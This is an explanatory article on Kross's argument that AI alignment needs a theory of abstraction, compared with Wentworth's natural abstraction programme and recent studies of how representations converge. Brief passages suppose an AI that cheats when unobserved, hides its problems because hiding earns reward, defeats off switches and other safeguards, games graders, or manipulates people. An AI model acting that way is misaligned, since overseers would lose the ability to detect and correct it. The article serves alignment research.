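# Nicholas Kross's argument that alignment needs a wider theory of abstraction than the natural abstraction hypothesis

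## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the origin of Kross's essay

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. John Wentworth, who publishes mostly on the forum LessWrong, has a long-running alignment research programme. It starts from the question of whether an AI system that has learned from the same world as people will contain anything that matches their concepts, such as trees, temperatures and tennis matches. Wentworth conjectures that it usually will, and this conjecture is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. In May 2023 the blogger Nicholas Kross published a short essay, "Abstraction is Bigger than Natural Abstraction", about how much of Wentworth's programme depends on the conjecture being true.

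### What an abstraction is

An abstraction is a description of something that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. *Public Static* (Wentworth, 2020) uses the example of a street map of New York. The map leaves out potholes, water mains and building facades, but someone walking from Times Square to Central Park can still rely on it to find the shortest route. The sentence "I am going to play tennis" works similarly. It leaves out the court, the racket and the opponent, but a friend who hears it can make a fair guess about whether the speaker will answer the phone in the next hour.

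Wentworth's definition requires the remaining information to support reliable predictions about some aspects of the original. Kross uses a looser definition, in which anything that discards part of the information about an object and returns the rest counts as an abstraction, whether or not the rest is useful. Almost every description fits this definition. A theory of abstraction therefore has to restore Wentworth's condition, because it is meant to be a general account of which information people can discard and still make useful predictions.

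Even with the condition, Wentworth saw a hole in the definition. Someone who may choose the questions after seeing the description can always pick ones that it happens to answer, and then anything is a map of anything. The repair is to settle the questions beforehand and ask only about things "far away", which influence the object and feel its influence only through many noisy intermediate steps. Write X for all the details of the object, f(X) for a summary of them, and Y for something far away. The summary is good enough when

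P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so that an observer who has only the summary predicts Y as well as one who has every detail. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, for instance, the exact voltages in the processor matter to components a few microns away. What appears on the screen depends on the numbers alone, because noise inside the chip wipes out the rest.

### The gas in the box

Wentworth's standard example is a gas, and *The Plan* (2025), the latest of the yearly posts on the programme, works through it. A complete description of 10²³ molecules bouncing around in a closed box needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or 6 × 10²³ numbers in all.

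Now suppose an observer has measured everything extremely well but not perfectly. Each collision between two molecules multiplies the observer's uncertainty about their velocities. If the factor were ten (a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy), an error of one part in 10²⁰ would be as large as the velocity itself after twenty collisions. A molecule of ordinary air goes through billions of collisions a second, so the detailed measurements are soon useless.

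Some quantities are exceptions. Collisions pass energy between molecules without changing the total, and the number of molecules and the volume of the box also stay the same. After a short time, an observer who wants to predict the gas can do no better than apply the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the formula for how molecular velocities spread out at a given temperature, using those three numbers.

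This reasoning applies whoever the observer is and whatever they want to know. A human, an alien and a superintelligent machine all have some uncertainty about a real gas, and the collisions amplify it. Even an observer who wants to know only where one particular molecule will be in an hour can do no better than use the gas's energy, particle number and volume. But the details do matter for the next few collisions, and a very precise observer could use them.

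A gas is also an unusually easy example, because physicists know which quantities it conserves and chaos erases all other information. There is no list as clear as this for a tree or a promise.

### The hypothesis in three parts

Wentworth's bet is that the rest of the world resembles the gas more than one might expect. The statement that LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page reproduces from Wentworth's 2021 project introduction contains three separable claims:

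- **The world.** For most systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, which means that it takes far fewer numbers to write down.
- **Human concepts.** These low-dimensional summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use.
- **Other minds.** A wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same summaries and reason with them.

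Any of these claims could fail without all the others failing. Compact summaries might exist, but people might form their concepts from habit, culture or bodily need instead. Or people might use the compact summaries while an AI system with different data and limits uses something else. The claim about other minds matters most for alignment, because if it holds, a human concept would have a counterpart inside a machine.

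The gas example directly supports the claim about the world. It gives weaker support to the claim about other minds, because it shows which information is worth having but not whether a given neural network will represent it. Representing that information makes prediction more efficient, which suggests only that networks will tend to do so.

Wentworth has also stated the claim about human concepts at different strengths. In the 2021 wording, the summaries are "exactly" the concepts that humans typically use, while in slides for a talk on the subject, Wentworth makes the claim about "most human concepts". The second version is much easier to defend, but it leaves open the awkward possibility that the concepts alignment needs most, such as what is good for a person, are among the exceptions.

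### Natural latents

When Kross wrote the essay, Wentworth had several partial formalisations of a natural abstraction. The main mathematical post on the current candidate, the natural latent, came out that December. A later paper by Wentworth and David Lorell gives the fullest statement of it.

A latent is a variable in a model that is not observed directly, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over the parts X₁, …, Xₙ of a system when it satisfies two conditions. Redundancy requires that each part alone be enough to work out the latent: Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i. Real systems rarely satisfy this exactly, so the approximate version requires only that each part leave little uncertainty about the latent, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Mediation requires that, once Λ is known, the parts give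 no further information about one another: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ). The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, the molecular details in one corner of the box give no information about those in a distant corner.

The purpose of the definition is to support a theorem about translation, which here means matching a concept in one mind to its equivalent or closest counterpart in another. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever one he uses. This follows because information about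 Alice's latent is present in both parts, and Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts share, so Bob's latent must contain Alice's.

The converse also holds. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, or all of X₂, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee a translation from either choice only if her latent can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

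The result allows for some error. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

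The theorem's assumptions are most open to doubt. Natural latents do not exist for every system. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into parts and must predict those parts equally well, so the exact guarantee does not cover anything that an AI system predicts much better than people do. The theorem also does not help anyone find the internal state that corresponds to a given word. The forum version of *Natural Latents* opened with the claim that a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent always implies the existence of the strict kind, even when the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell later added that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem is still open.

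### What Wentworth wants to do with it

The hypothesis matters to Wentworth because of the plan for alignment described in *The Plan* (2023). He hopes researchers will clear up their confusions about agency and abstraction until interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal states represent and do, becomes reliable and keeps working on new systems. They would then look through an AI system's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal, and "Retarget the Search" towards it.

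The plan assumes that a capable AI system contains some general process that searches for ways to reach a goal. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an outside summary of the research agenda, describes retargeting as finding the components that work like a utility function, which scores how good an outcome is, and replacing calls to them with calls to "user values". These values would be written in concepts the AI already has. For example, if a system ranks its plans by expected profit, its operators would leave the planning machinery alone and connect the ranking step to the system's own concept of what its users want.

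This only works if the system has such a concept and the operators can find it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls part of this difficulty the pointers problem. The inputs to human values are variables in people's models of the world, not the low-level state of the universe. Someone who wants to protect a forest cares about trees and has no list of atomic positions to give the AI. So the operators need to know what corresponds to "tree" in the AI's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Natural latents are meant to link people's concepts to the AI's.

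Wentworth treats the plan as the median of many possible plans, and has concentrated on abstraction because he thinks most of them get stuck there. The 2025 edition of *The Plan* keeps the same outline. Earlier editions had already been published when Kross took up the subject.

### The contest entry

Kross is a blogger and editor who helped run an effective altruism club at RIT in New York State, according to Kross's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. On 31 May 2023, Kross cross-posted the essay from a personal blog as an entry for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest.

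Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had launched the contest that March. Schukraft (2023) explains in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the foundation wanted new considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI might arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Readers quoted passages from the contest announcement under Open Philanthropy's forum post about the winners. According to those passages, panelists' estimates of the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, if such systems arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Entries could try to shift these estimates, clarify a concept, or identify a crux, and Kross's essay fits the last two aims better.

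The contest drew 135 submissions and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 each. Kross's essay did not win, but this is weak evidence about its quality. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and added in the forum discussion that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. An essay in favour of an existing alignment programme was therefore not an obvious candidate.

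The essay drew little response. It had 18 points and no comments in a LessWrong listing saved in April 2025, and no comments in a copy of the Effective Altruism Forum version saved in May 2025. An April 2023 post by Kross, which urged people to write more clearly, got more attention, with 71 points and eight comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay is missing from a copy of LessWrong's *Abstraction* index that runs to mid-December 2025 and from a May 2026 copy of Kross's list of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and no reason is given on either page.

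Kross defends a wider form of Wentworth's programme, although the essay's title reads like an attack on Wentworth. Kross argues that people who want to control what an AI system aims at need a theory of abstraction whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

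## Kross's argument, step by step

Kross sees two uses for a theory of abstraction. People could apply it to AI systems from outside, to predict and so control how they think, and could also use it inside those systems, to point them at goals that people care about. Kross does not number the steps of the argument, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Aligning an AI system requires steering its cognition, which means changing a mind so that its final goal (what it pursues for its own sake) depends on something the steerer put in.
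2. Human minds are bounded, and no person can follow everything that goes on inside an advanced AI.
3. So any steering mechanism that people can use has to discard most of the information about the AI and show them the rest.
4. The AI is bounded too. It cannot simulate the world particle by particle, so it also has to use abstractions.
5. So steering means linking the abstractions in which people express what they want to the abstractions in which the AI thinks.
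6. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the link runs through concepts that people and the AI share.
7. If the hypothesis is false, people have to translate their concepts directly into the AI's.
8. Either way, they need a theory of abstraction.

### The approval switch

Kross uses a deliberately bad idea to show why people need a simplified view of an AI. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time. Suppose that before any weight changes, a human operator gets a complete description of the change and clicks "yes" to allow it or "no" to veto it.

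Kross gives two main reasons why nobody would want this switch. First, a person cannot work out what a tiny change to one weight implies. Kross compares the operator to a five-year-old trying to fly a Boeing 747 using its unlabelled circuits. Second, the checking would take so many resources that whoever builds the first dangerously powerful AI would not bother with it.

The figures in this example are illustrative and are not Kross's. If a network has 7 billion weights and an operator approves one change every second without sleeping, a single update of the whole network would take about 222 years, at 31.6 million seconds per year. A training run consists of many thousands of updates. A million operators could get through one update in about two hours, but none of them would know what they had agreed to.

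Kross introduces the switch as a trivial case of a steering mechanism that discards information. It fits the essay's loose definition of an abstraction, since the operator's click reduces a full description to a single yes or no. But it is useless, so discarding information is not enough. The operator needs a description that keeps the right information and that a human mind can use to make accurate predictions. A driver who turns the steering wheel left knows the car will go left without having to think about the steering column.

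Existing theory had not fully dealt with the second requirement. In the comments on Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?*, a reader asked whether a summary would still count as an abstraction if someone encrypted it and hid the key behind a very hard computational problem. Wentworth replied that the posts had generally assumed unlimited computing power, and that he expected a version with realistic limits to look similar. Kross's argument starts from the limits of human minds, so it needs that version.

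### What bounded minds do and do not imply

Kross thinks an advanced AI is overwhelmingly likely to use abstractions, because simulating reality at the quantum level would take so much computing power. This is hard to dispute. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a March 2023 review that criticises other parts of Wentworth's programme, accepts this too, on the grounds that any mind is far smaller than the universe it deals with.

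But the review also points out that different minds could, in principle, discard different information. A rotating gear has a speed ω and a temperature T. One system might track both, while another tracks only the combination aω + bT for some fixed numbers a and b. The second system is using an abstraction, but nobody can recover the temperature from that one number. Varying a and b gives endlessly many slightly different summaries. So an AI can contain many abstractions and still have nothing inside it that matches a particular human concept.

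Similarly, people's need for a simple way to control an AI doesn't mean one exists. A commenter on *The Plan 2023 Version* argued optimistically that a large system must have fairly simple structure if anything is to steer it. A human body has some 40 trillion cells, and a brain that had to manage every tiny causal factor could not even move a hand. Another commenter answered that the things people want to control may not be the things the system itself controls. The body probably regulated its weight well in the environment where humans evolved, but this hasn't given doctors an easy way to stop obesity. An AI could likewise have simple internal controls that don't help its operators control what they care about.

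The argument also conflates simplified descriptions of an AI with translations of human concepts into the AI's ontology. A description such as "this system cheats when it thinks nobody is checking" is useful for prediction, but it doesn't translate any human concept into the AI's ontology. Kross wants a theory that covers both kinds of abstraction, but gives little reason to think that one theory will.

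### Does alignment require steering?

Kross defines steering as setting a final goal, and a companion post from May 2023, *My AI alignment research agenda and threat model right now*, explains this focus on goals. It argues that an AI far smarter than any group of people could defeat every safeguard that does not direct its motivation, so locked server rooms and off switches would not work for long.

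That is a reason to worry about very capable systems with goals of their own, but much less of a reason to worry about other systems. A program can play Go better than any human, and its owner can still switch it off without anyone having given it the final goal of accepting shutdown. If useful AI systems can stay like this, people can have some safety without steering in the essay's sense.

Kross recognises other exceptions elsewhere. In the companion post, Kross calls not building superhuman AI, at least for now, the simplest solution, but expects one of several well-funded groups to build it anyway. A follow-up, *My Central Alignment Priority (2 July 2023)*, lists "steering not needed, alignment by default" among the possible outcomes. Kross sets that outcome aside because it takes no effort to bring about. This makes sense for someone choosing what to work on, but if the outcome is possible,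 steering isn't strictly necessary.

Some approaches that look like exceptions also fit the definition. Potham and Harms (2025) propose building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them. Developers would not have to write a full account of human values, but they would still be giving the AI a final goal. "Control" would also have to mean the same thing to the AI as it does to them.

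The best repair is to narrow the premise, for example to the claim that anyone who builds an AI capable of defeating external safeguards has to influence what it aims at. This reconstruction stays close to Kross's views, because the companion post already describes steering more broadly than the essay does, as directing an AI's thought patterns, goals and development. The narrower premise no longer covers weaker systems or a world that doesn't build superhuman AI, but it still covers the case Kross is most worried about.

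### Newton, Einstein and the need for a theory

Kross raises the most serious objection to the conclusion. Isaac Newton worked out the laws of motion without "minimal maps", Wentworth's term for summaries that keep exactly the information needed to answer a chosen set of questions. Albert Einstein probably didn't use a probability graph to develop general relativity. So perhaps people can steer AI well enough to avoid catastrophe without a theory of abstraction, especially if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false and there are no shared concepts to find.

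Kross replies that if there are no natural abstractions, the problem of what to discard only moves to a different step. If people and the AI share concepts, people can convert a concept of their own into the shared version and then into the AI's. Otherwise they have to convert it directly, and they would need to understand the AI's concepts well enough to change them and predict how its behaviour would change.

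This works as an answer to "why bother if the hypothesis is false?" In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects something like this false case, with AI systems whose ontologies are fundamentally alien to people, at least where it matters. Anyone trying to give such a system a goal would still face the translation problem, and it would be harder.

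But the reply doesn't deal with Newton, who also had to decide what to discard. For many purposes he could treat a planet as a point with a mass, ignoring its colour and the shape of its mountains, without a general account of when simplifications work. People solve problems of this kind all the time without a theory of them. Kross's premises therefore show that alignment uses abstractions, but not that it needs a general theory of abstraction.

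Material in Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) could repair the argument. Wentworth admits that practice often comes before theory. Markets and reputation got manufacturers to make decent nails long before anyone had a good mathematical account of either. People could also see that the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, was secure before anyone could prove it. Someone might similarly stumble on a way to align AI. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often with disastrous results, because it is hard to tell which parts of a working arrangement make it work.

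Kross illustrates what theory adds with a piece of secure equipment that leaks a radio signal. The engineers ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. But correlation measures only straight-line relationships, and a clever adversary extracts the secret with more complicated statistics. If the engineers had instead ensured zero mutual information, meaning that the leaked signal is statistically independent of the internal ones, no analysis of the leak could have revealed the secret.

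The repaired argument, again a reconstruction and not something Kross wrote, contrasts Newton's work with alignment. Newton could compare his predictions with the sky, a wrong prediction hurt nobody, and the planets did not exploit flaws in his theory. People aligning a very capable AI may not find out that they discarded the wrong information until it is too late to fix the mistake. They therefore need to know in advance what they can safely discard, and a theory of abstraction is supposed to provide that knowledge.

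The repaired argument depends on two further claims. One is that failures will stay hidden. Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that they may, because an AI could conceal its problems, become dangerous too quickly for a second attempt, or learn from training that hiding problems earns reward. If developers can usually catch failures while they are still small, they can proceed much more as Newton did.

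The other claim is that only a general theory will suffice. Mutual information solves the radio problem without explaining trees or tennis, and an account of how one type of network represents goals might be enough to align that type. But Wentworth thinks narrow approaches run into the general question anyway. Researchers pick a convenient unit, such as a single neuron, and find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that they picked the wrong unit, and finding the right one requires an account of what makes a unit right. They also need a reliable way to represent the human concept they want to match to that unit.

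A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* complained that Wentworth looks at a few examples and then tries to jump straight to a general theory. The reader recommended studying particular words in detail and generalising slowly. Wentworth argues for theory in that post because engineering tends to work where people already understand the foundations. This is plausible, but Newton's mechanics is a theory of motion, so its success supports specific theories at least as much as a general theory of abstraction.

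Even a general theory of abstraction need not be Wentworth's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a separate theory, causal abstraction, to explain what it takes for a system such as a neural network to implement a given computation. Kross's argument gives no reason to prefer either theory.

Researchers with a theory of abstraction could also find that some concepts can't be translated. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, suspects that some of the concepts alignment researchers most want to translate have no precise version. People distinguish advice from manipulation, but Byrnes argues that they do so using a confused picture of free will, in which a person's real choices have no earlier causes. An AI that models people accurately would represent every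 choice as having earlier causes. If Byrnes is right, understanding abstraction would help researchers see why the translation fails, but they would still need another way to stop the AI manipulating people.

### Should the argument lower one's estimate of catastrophe?

The essay ends by discussing the probability of catastrophe, one of the contest's subjects. Kross writes that this probability should go down if the abstraction programme is correct, because settling on an approach should make alignment more tractable, though not necessarily easy or quick.

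The trouble is that the argument is about what alignment needs. Learning that success depends on a difficult theory closes off the routes that would have worked without it, and this can't be good news by itself. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that alignment needs a theory of abstraction, and a 20% chance that researchers will find one in time. With the theory, alignment succeeds 60% of the time. Without it, alignment succeeds 30% of the time if the theory was unnecessary and never if it was necessary. Then:

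- if the theory is necessary, the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%;
- if it is unnecessary, the chance is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 36%;
- before finding out which, the observer's estimate is the average, 24%.

An observer whom Kross convinces should therefore lower their estimate from 24% to 12%, unless the discovery changes what researchers do. If researchers drop hopeless projects and work on the theory instead, their chance of finding it in time might rise. The observer would have reason to be more optimistic than at the start only if that chance rose above 40%. A funder might be able to cause such a shift, but a reader who only revises a forecast does not.

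Kross may use "correct" in the stronger sense that the programme is likely to work. That would be good news, but the essay's main argument doesn't support it. Kross also says, reasonably, that alignment is simpler if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. But anyone who would be relieved to learn that the hypothesis is true should be more worried if they learn it is false, so they shouldn't change their estimate of how hard alignment is until there is evidence either way.

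Solving steering would also leave open the question of what to steer towards. In the companion post, Kross warns that solving steering while neglecting the choice of values could create s-risks, which are risks of futures with suffering on an enormous scale. The July follow-up adds that if someone solves steering first, a trusted group has to make good use of the solution before it leaks or others rediscover it. Kross decided there to work on the choice of goals first and to record any interesting ideas about steering in private.

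## How Kross's position compares with Wentworth's

Wentworth already works on most of the wider theory that Kross wants, for reasons that go well beyond the natural abstraction hypothesis. The two differ mainly over what people could still do if the hypothesis failed badly.

### Abstraction as a bottleneck

Wentworth makes his fullest case in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, which came out after Kross's essay. He looks for "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that block many different plans. Someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 couldn't know which design would work, but almost any design would need quick prototypes and a way to see the electric fields inside them. Wentworth reasons that a subproblem that blocks many of the plans he can think of will probably also block plans he hasn't thought of.

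He sees abstraction as an obstacle to three quite different approaches to alignment. One is interpretability, where researchers tend to pick units that are easy to measure but don't match single concepts. He sums up this problem as "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology".

He illustrates it with a company that has one team piling up rocks and another testing widgets. Their manager tells them to consult each other only about floor space. The widget team then plans to install a giant resonator that will shake the whole building, and nobody warns the rock team, because the resonator doesn't affect floor space. Which divisions are safe depends on the work itself, and people have to discover them. In the same way, a researcher who insists on describing a network as a decision tree may need an enormous tree, and may wrongly conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated.

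The network's concept must also be translated into terms people understand. Plain English may not be good enough, because someone would have to check that a reader understands the words in the sense that matches the concept. Wentworth would prefer something mathematical.

The other two approaches are more philosophical. Some theorists study agents that are part of the world they act on, and want a mathematical test for whether something copies itself, as a bacterium does. Most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as a copy. Others think that people are too bad at moral philosophy to tell an AI what they want, and that people must first learn to do philosophy better. Wentworth guesses that 60–80% of philosophy is finding precise definitions for intuitive concepts.

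All these problems would exist even if AI systems had quite different concepts from people, so Wentworth already agrees with Kross to this extent. But Wentworth chose the three approaches himself, and two of them were theoretical, so they are weak evidence about the plans of engineers who intend to test and fix their systems as they go.

Kross goes further than Wentworth in one respect, because Kross thinks people need a theory of abstraction even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Wentworth has given a roughly 10% chance to "alignment by default", in which networks learn human concepts by themselves and ordinary training with rewards happens to point them at the right ones. Nobody would need a theory in that case. Wentworth expects networks to learn the shared concepts, but doubts that training will point them at the right ones, because human raters make predictable mistakes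 and a system that learns to maximise their ratings learns the mistakes too.

### Physical systems and trained minds

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth divides the work into two "prongs". In the "territory-first" prong, researchers start from physical systems and look for summaries that suit them regardless of the observer. The gas in the box is the main example, and natural latents came out of this work. In the "mind-first" prong, researchers would train a network on images or video of the real world, work out how it represents that data, repeat this with other architectures and datasets, and look for what stays the same. Ideally, they would learn how networks store patterns before knowing which patterns are there, and could then identify the natural abstractions in a network.

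Wentworth's work already had these two prongs in 2023, before they had these names. He hoped to combine them in a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in a brain and certain structures in a trained network both tend to match the same structures in the environment. Researchers could then use the environment to translate between the brain and the network.

The mind-first prong covers much of what Kross wants for predicting AI systems from outside. The grand theorem would help with that and with setting the systems' goals, but only where people's abstractions and the AI's correspond to the same things in the environment. If the AI's abstractions correspond to different things, the environment can't be used to translate between them and people's. Kross wants a direct translation for such cases.

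Even then the mind-first prong could help. It assumes that different networks store patterns by similar rules, not that they store the same patterns. Similarly, someone who knows an alphabet can at least begin to read two texts written in it, even if the texts are about different things. Kross's wider theory needs either common rules of this kind or a separate account of each AI system. So Wentworth's programme covers most of Kross's scope, but it helps much less with concepts that people and AI systems don't share.

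### A programme that doesn't assume convergence

Some research on abstraction leaves this question open from the start. In *Research agenda*, Erik Jenner (2023) proposed a general theory of how to simplify computations, including neural networks. For example, someone who wants to understand the Linux operating system finds out what the main modules are and how they interact, rather than reading all the code. Jenner wanted to know which simplifications of this kind exist for a given computation, and which are useful for a given purpose.

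The central condition is that a simplified description should run by itself. Write s for the computation's complete state, T(s) for its state one step later, and α(s) for a summary of the state. The summary is consistent if there is some rule R such that

α(T(s)) = R(α(s)),

so that summarising after a step gives the same result as applying R to the earlier summary. Take a counter that goes up by one at each step (this example is not Jenner's). Its last digit is a consistent summary, because 7 is always followed by 8. Its first digit is not, because 1,500 leads to 1,501 while 1,999 leads to 2,000.

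A summary that keeps everything and one that keeps nothing also pass this test, though both are useless. Jenner therefore added that a good summary should be as small as possible and help predict whatever aspect of the output someone cares about. Jenner admitted that these vague additions hide much of the difficulty.

Unlike most interpretability research, the agenda doesn't require people to understand the summary. A monitoring program might check whether a network is using the same mechanism on a new input as on earlier ones, even if nobody knew what the mechanism did. This would help with predicting AI systems from outside, which Kross wants, even if the systems' concepts were very strange, but it wouldn't show how to give an AI a goal. Jenner had been working on the agenda for only about two months and was still unsure how it related to Wentworth's work.

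### Partial and extreme failure

Kross and Wentworth disagree about a world in which the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth supposes an extreme failure, in which nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into the AI's ontology. For example, the translation might be too long to fit inside the AI.

Full value alignment is then impossible, and so is getting the AI to do what people mean, because their instructions would lose their meaning when translated into the AI's concepts. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would keep whatever its own concept of "humans" covered, and might replace people with something that takes fewer resources. Wentworth says a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in a world where natural abstraction basically fails. He gives perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right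 about this.

A reader asked why such a capable AI couldn't simply learn how people think. Wentworth answered by describing a hypothetical AI that models everything directly as quantum fields. It could predict which sounds a person would make in reply to a question without using any concept of a person or a reply. It could also pass exams by predicting the grader's behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that this works only when there is a real person to predict. When nobody is checking the AI's actions, "would a human accept this?" has to refer to something inside the AI, which may not resemble human acceptance. Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build such a system, and was partly playing devil's advocate.

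Another commenter thought that extreme failure would be self-limiting, because an AI that couldn't understand what people want couldn't understand their physics books either, and would have to rediscover science through slow experiments. This is a good argument against the possibility of an AI that is both completely alien and immediately dangerous, but a weaker one against an AI that shares people's physics but not their ethics.

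Kross proposes direct translation if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false, which assumes that a translation exists. In Wentworth's extreme case, a theory of abstraction might at best show that there isn't one. That would be an excellent reason not to build the system, but it would not help anyone steer it.

In a partial failure, the translation exists but is long, so people need very high precision to get it into the AI. Wentworth says this is closer to what he would expect in Yudkowsky's world. For illustration, picking one translation out of 2ᴸ equally likely candidates takes L bits, and a yes-or-no judgement from a person supplies at most one bit. A 50-bit translation therefore needs at least 50 judgements, while a billion-bit translation needs at least a billion, which would take about 32 years at one per second.

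Here Kross has the better of it, because a long translation makes it more important to know which details can go. Wentworth's own account of approximation explains what a theory would have to deliver. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is for people, and V(x) the translated version that the AI pursues. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI picks x, the best outcome according to V, and y is the best outcome according to U, then

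U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

If a translation's error is at most ε everywhere, people lose at most 2ε, so a small error is fine. A translation that works in familiar situations but fails elsewhere is dangerous. Wentworth compares this to the Soviet nail factory that had to maximise the number of nails and made useless thumbtacks.

### How far do concepts converge?

Comparing the internal representations of different networks gives researchers some evidence about which kind of failure is more realistic. Much of the recent work tests the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They conjectured that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text.

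*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking positive result. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the lists from two different models normally have nothing obvious in common. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between pairs of models on two separate sets of a million text passages, without showing it the same passage in both forms. They trained it to produce embeddings that resembled the other model's, preserve the distances between texts, and recover the original embedding when translating back.

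They then gave it new passages and checked whether each translation was closest to the correct one of 8,192 candidates. Between models built on different underlying networks, this was true 82–100% of the time. Untranslated embeddings scored about zero. Scores were lower further from the training data, at 1–60% on medical records for the same kinds of pairs and 0–72% when one of the models had also learned from images.

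This is strong evidence that similar models trained on human writing arrange texts in similar ways, and Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and type of data. It also shows that engineers can sometimes translate between two ontologies without a theory of abstraction. But the researchers could check their translations against correct answers, which nobody has for what people value.

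Comparisons between image and text models are less encouraging. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used captioned images to measure how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in an image model and a language model. The average overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to choose from to 0.8% with 15 million. With that many items, the image model might match a car to others in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to others about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the detail differently. They also found that the overlap stopped rising with more recent language models.

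Part of that fall may come from how overlap is measured. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer together than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays roughly stable.

Other researchers disagree about what the models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but items still had similar neighbours across models. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that models also share a pattern of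 which items are related across the whole collection, but that exact distances match much less closely. Shi and colleagues traced some of these conflicts to differences in how strict the tests are, and argued that global convergence is still an open question.

Training data also affects how models represent concepts. In *Double Trouble* (2026), researchers trained language models on English plus one of eight other languages. They aligned pairs of models using 3,000 common English words, then tested where 1,000 other English concepts fell on contrasts such as red versus white. Even after alignment, the second language changed where the concepts fell, and different second languages sometimes moved the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast.

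A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that researchers train to break a network's activity into separate features, which they hope correspond to concepts. In a well-known negative result, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same network with the same data, changing only the random starting point. They paired up the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the features pointed in nearly the same direction. Only 42% were shared for a small network, Pythia 160M, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features still made sense to people.

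The two runs show that the autoencoder doesn't produce one definite list of concepts even for a single network. Because both runs used the same network, they can't show that two minds have different concepts. The result fits Wentworth's warning about choosing the ontology, since someone had to decide what kind of unit the autoencoder should extract. It is also weak evidence against the hypothesis, because sharply defined natural units should be easier to find in both runs.

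Together, these results look much more like partial convergence than extreme failure, but they compare AI systems with one another. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that two AI systems could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate it, switch it on and off, and measure its effects without being able to say what it means. This argument is conceptual, and we don't yet know how many such distinctions real models contain.

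### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

The evidence is also mostly about texts and pictures, and the concepts that matter most for alignment may behave differently. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* accepted that natural abstractions exist but made an exception for concepts that depend on how a particular mind works, such as love and humour, which may be much less natural for an AI than for humans.

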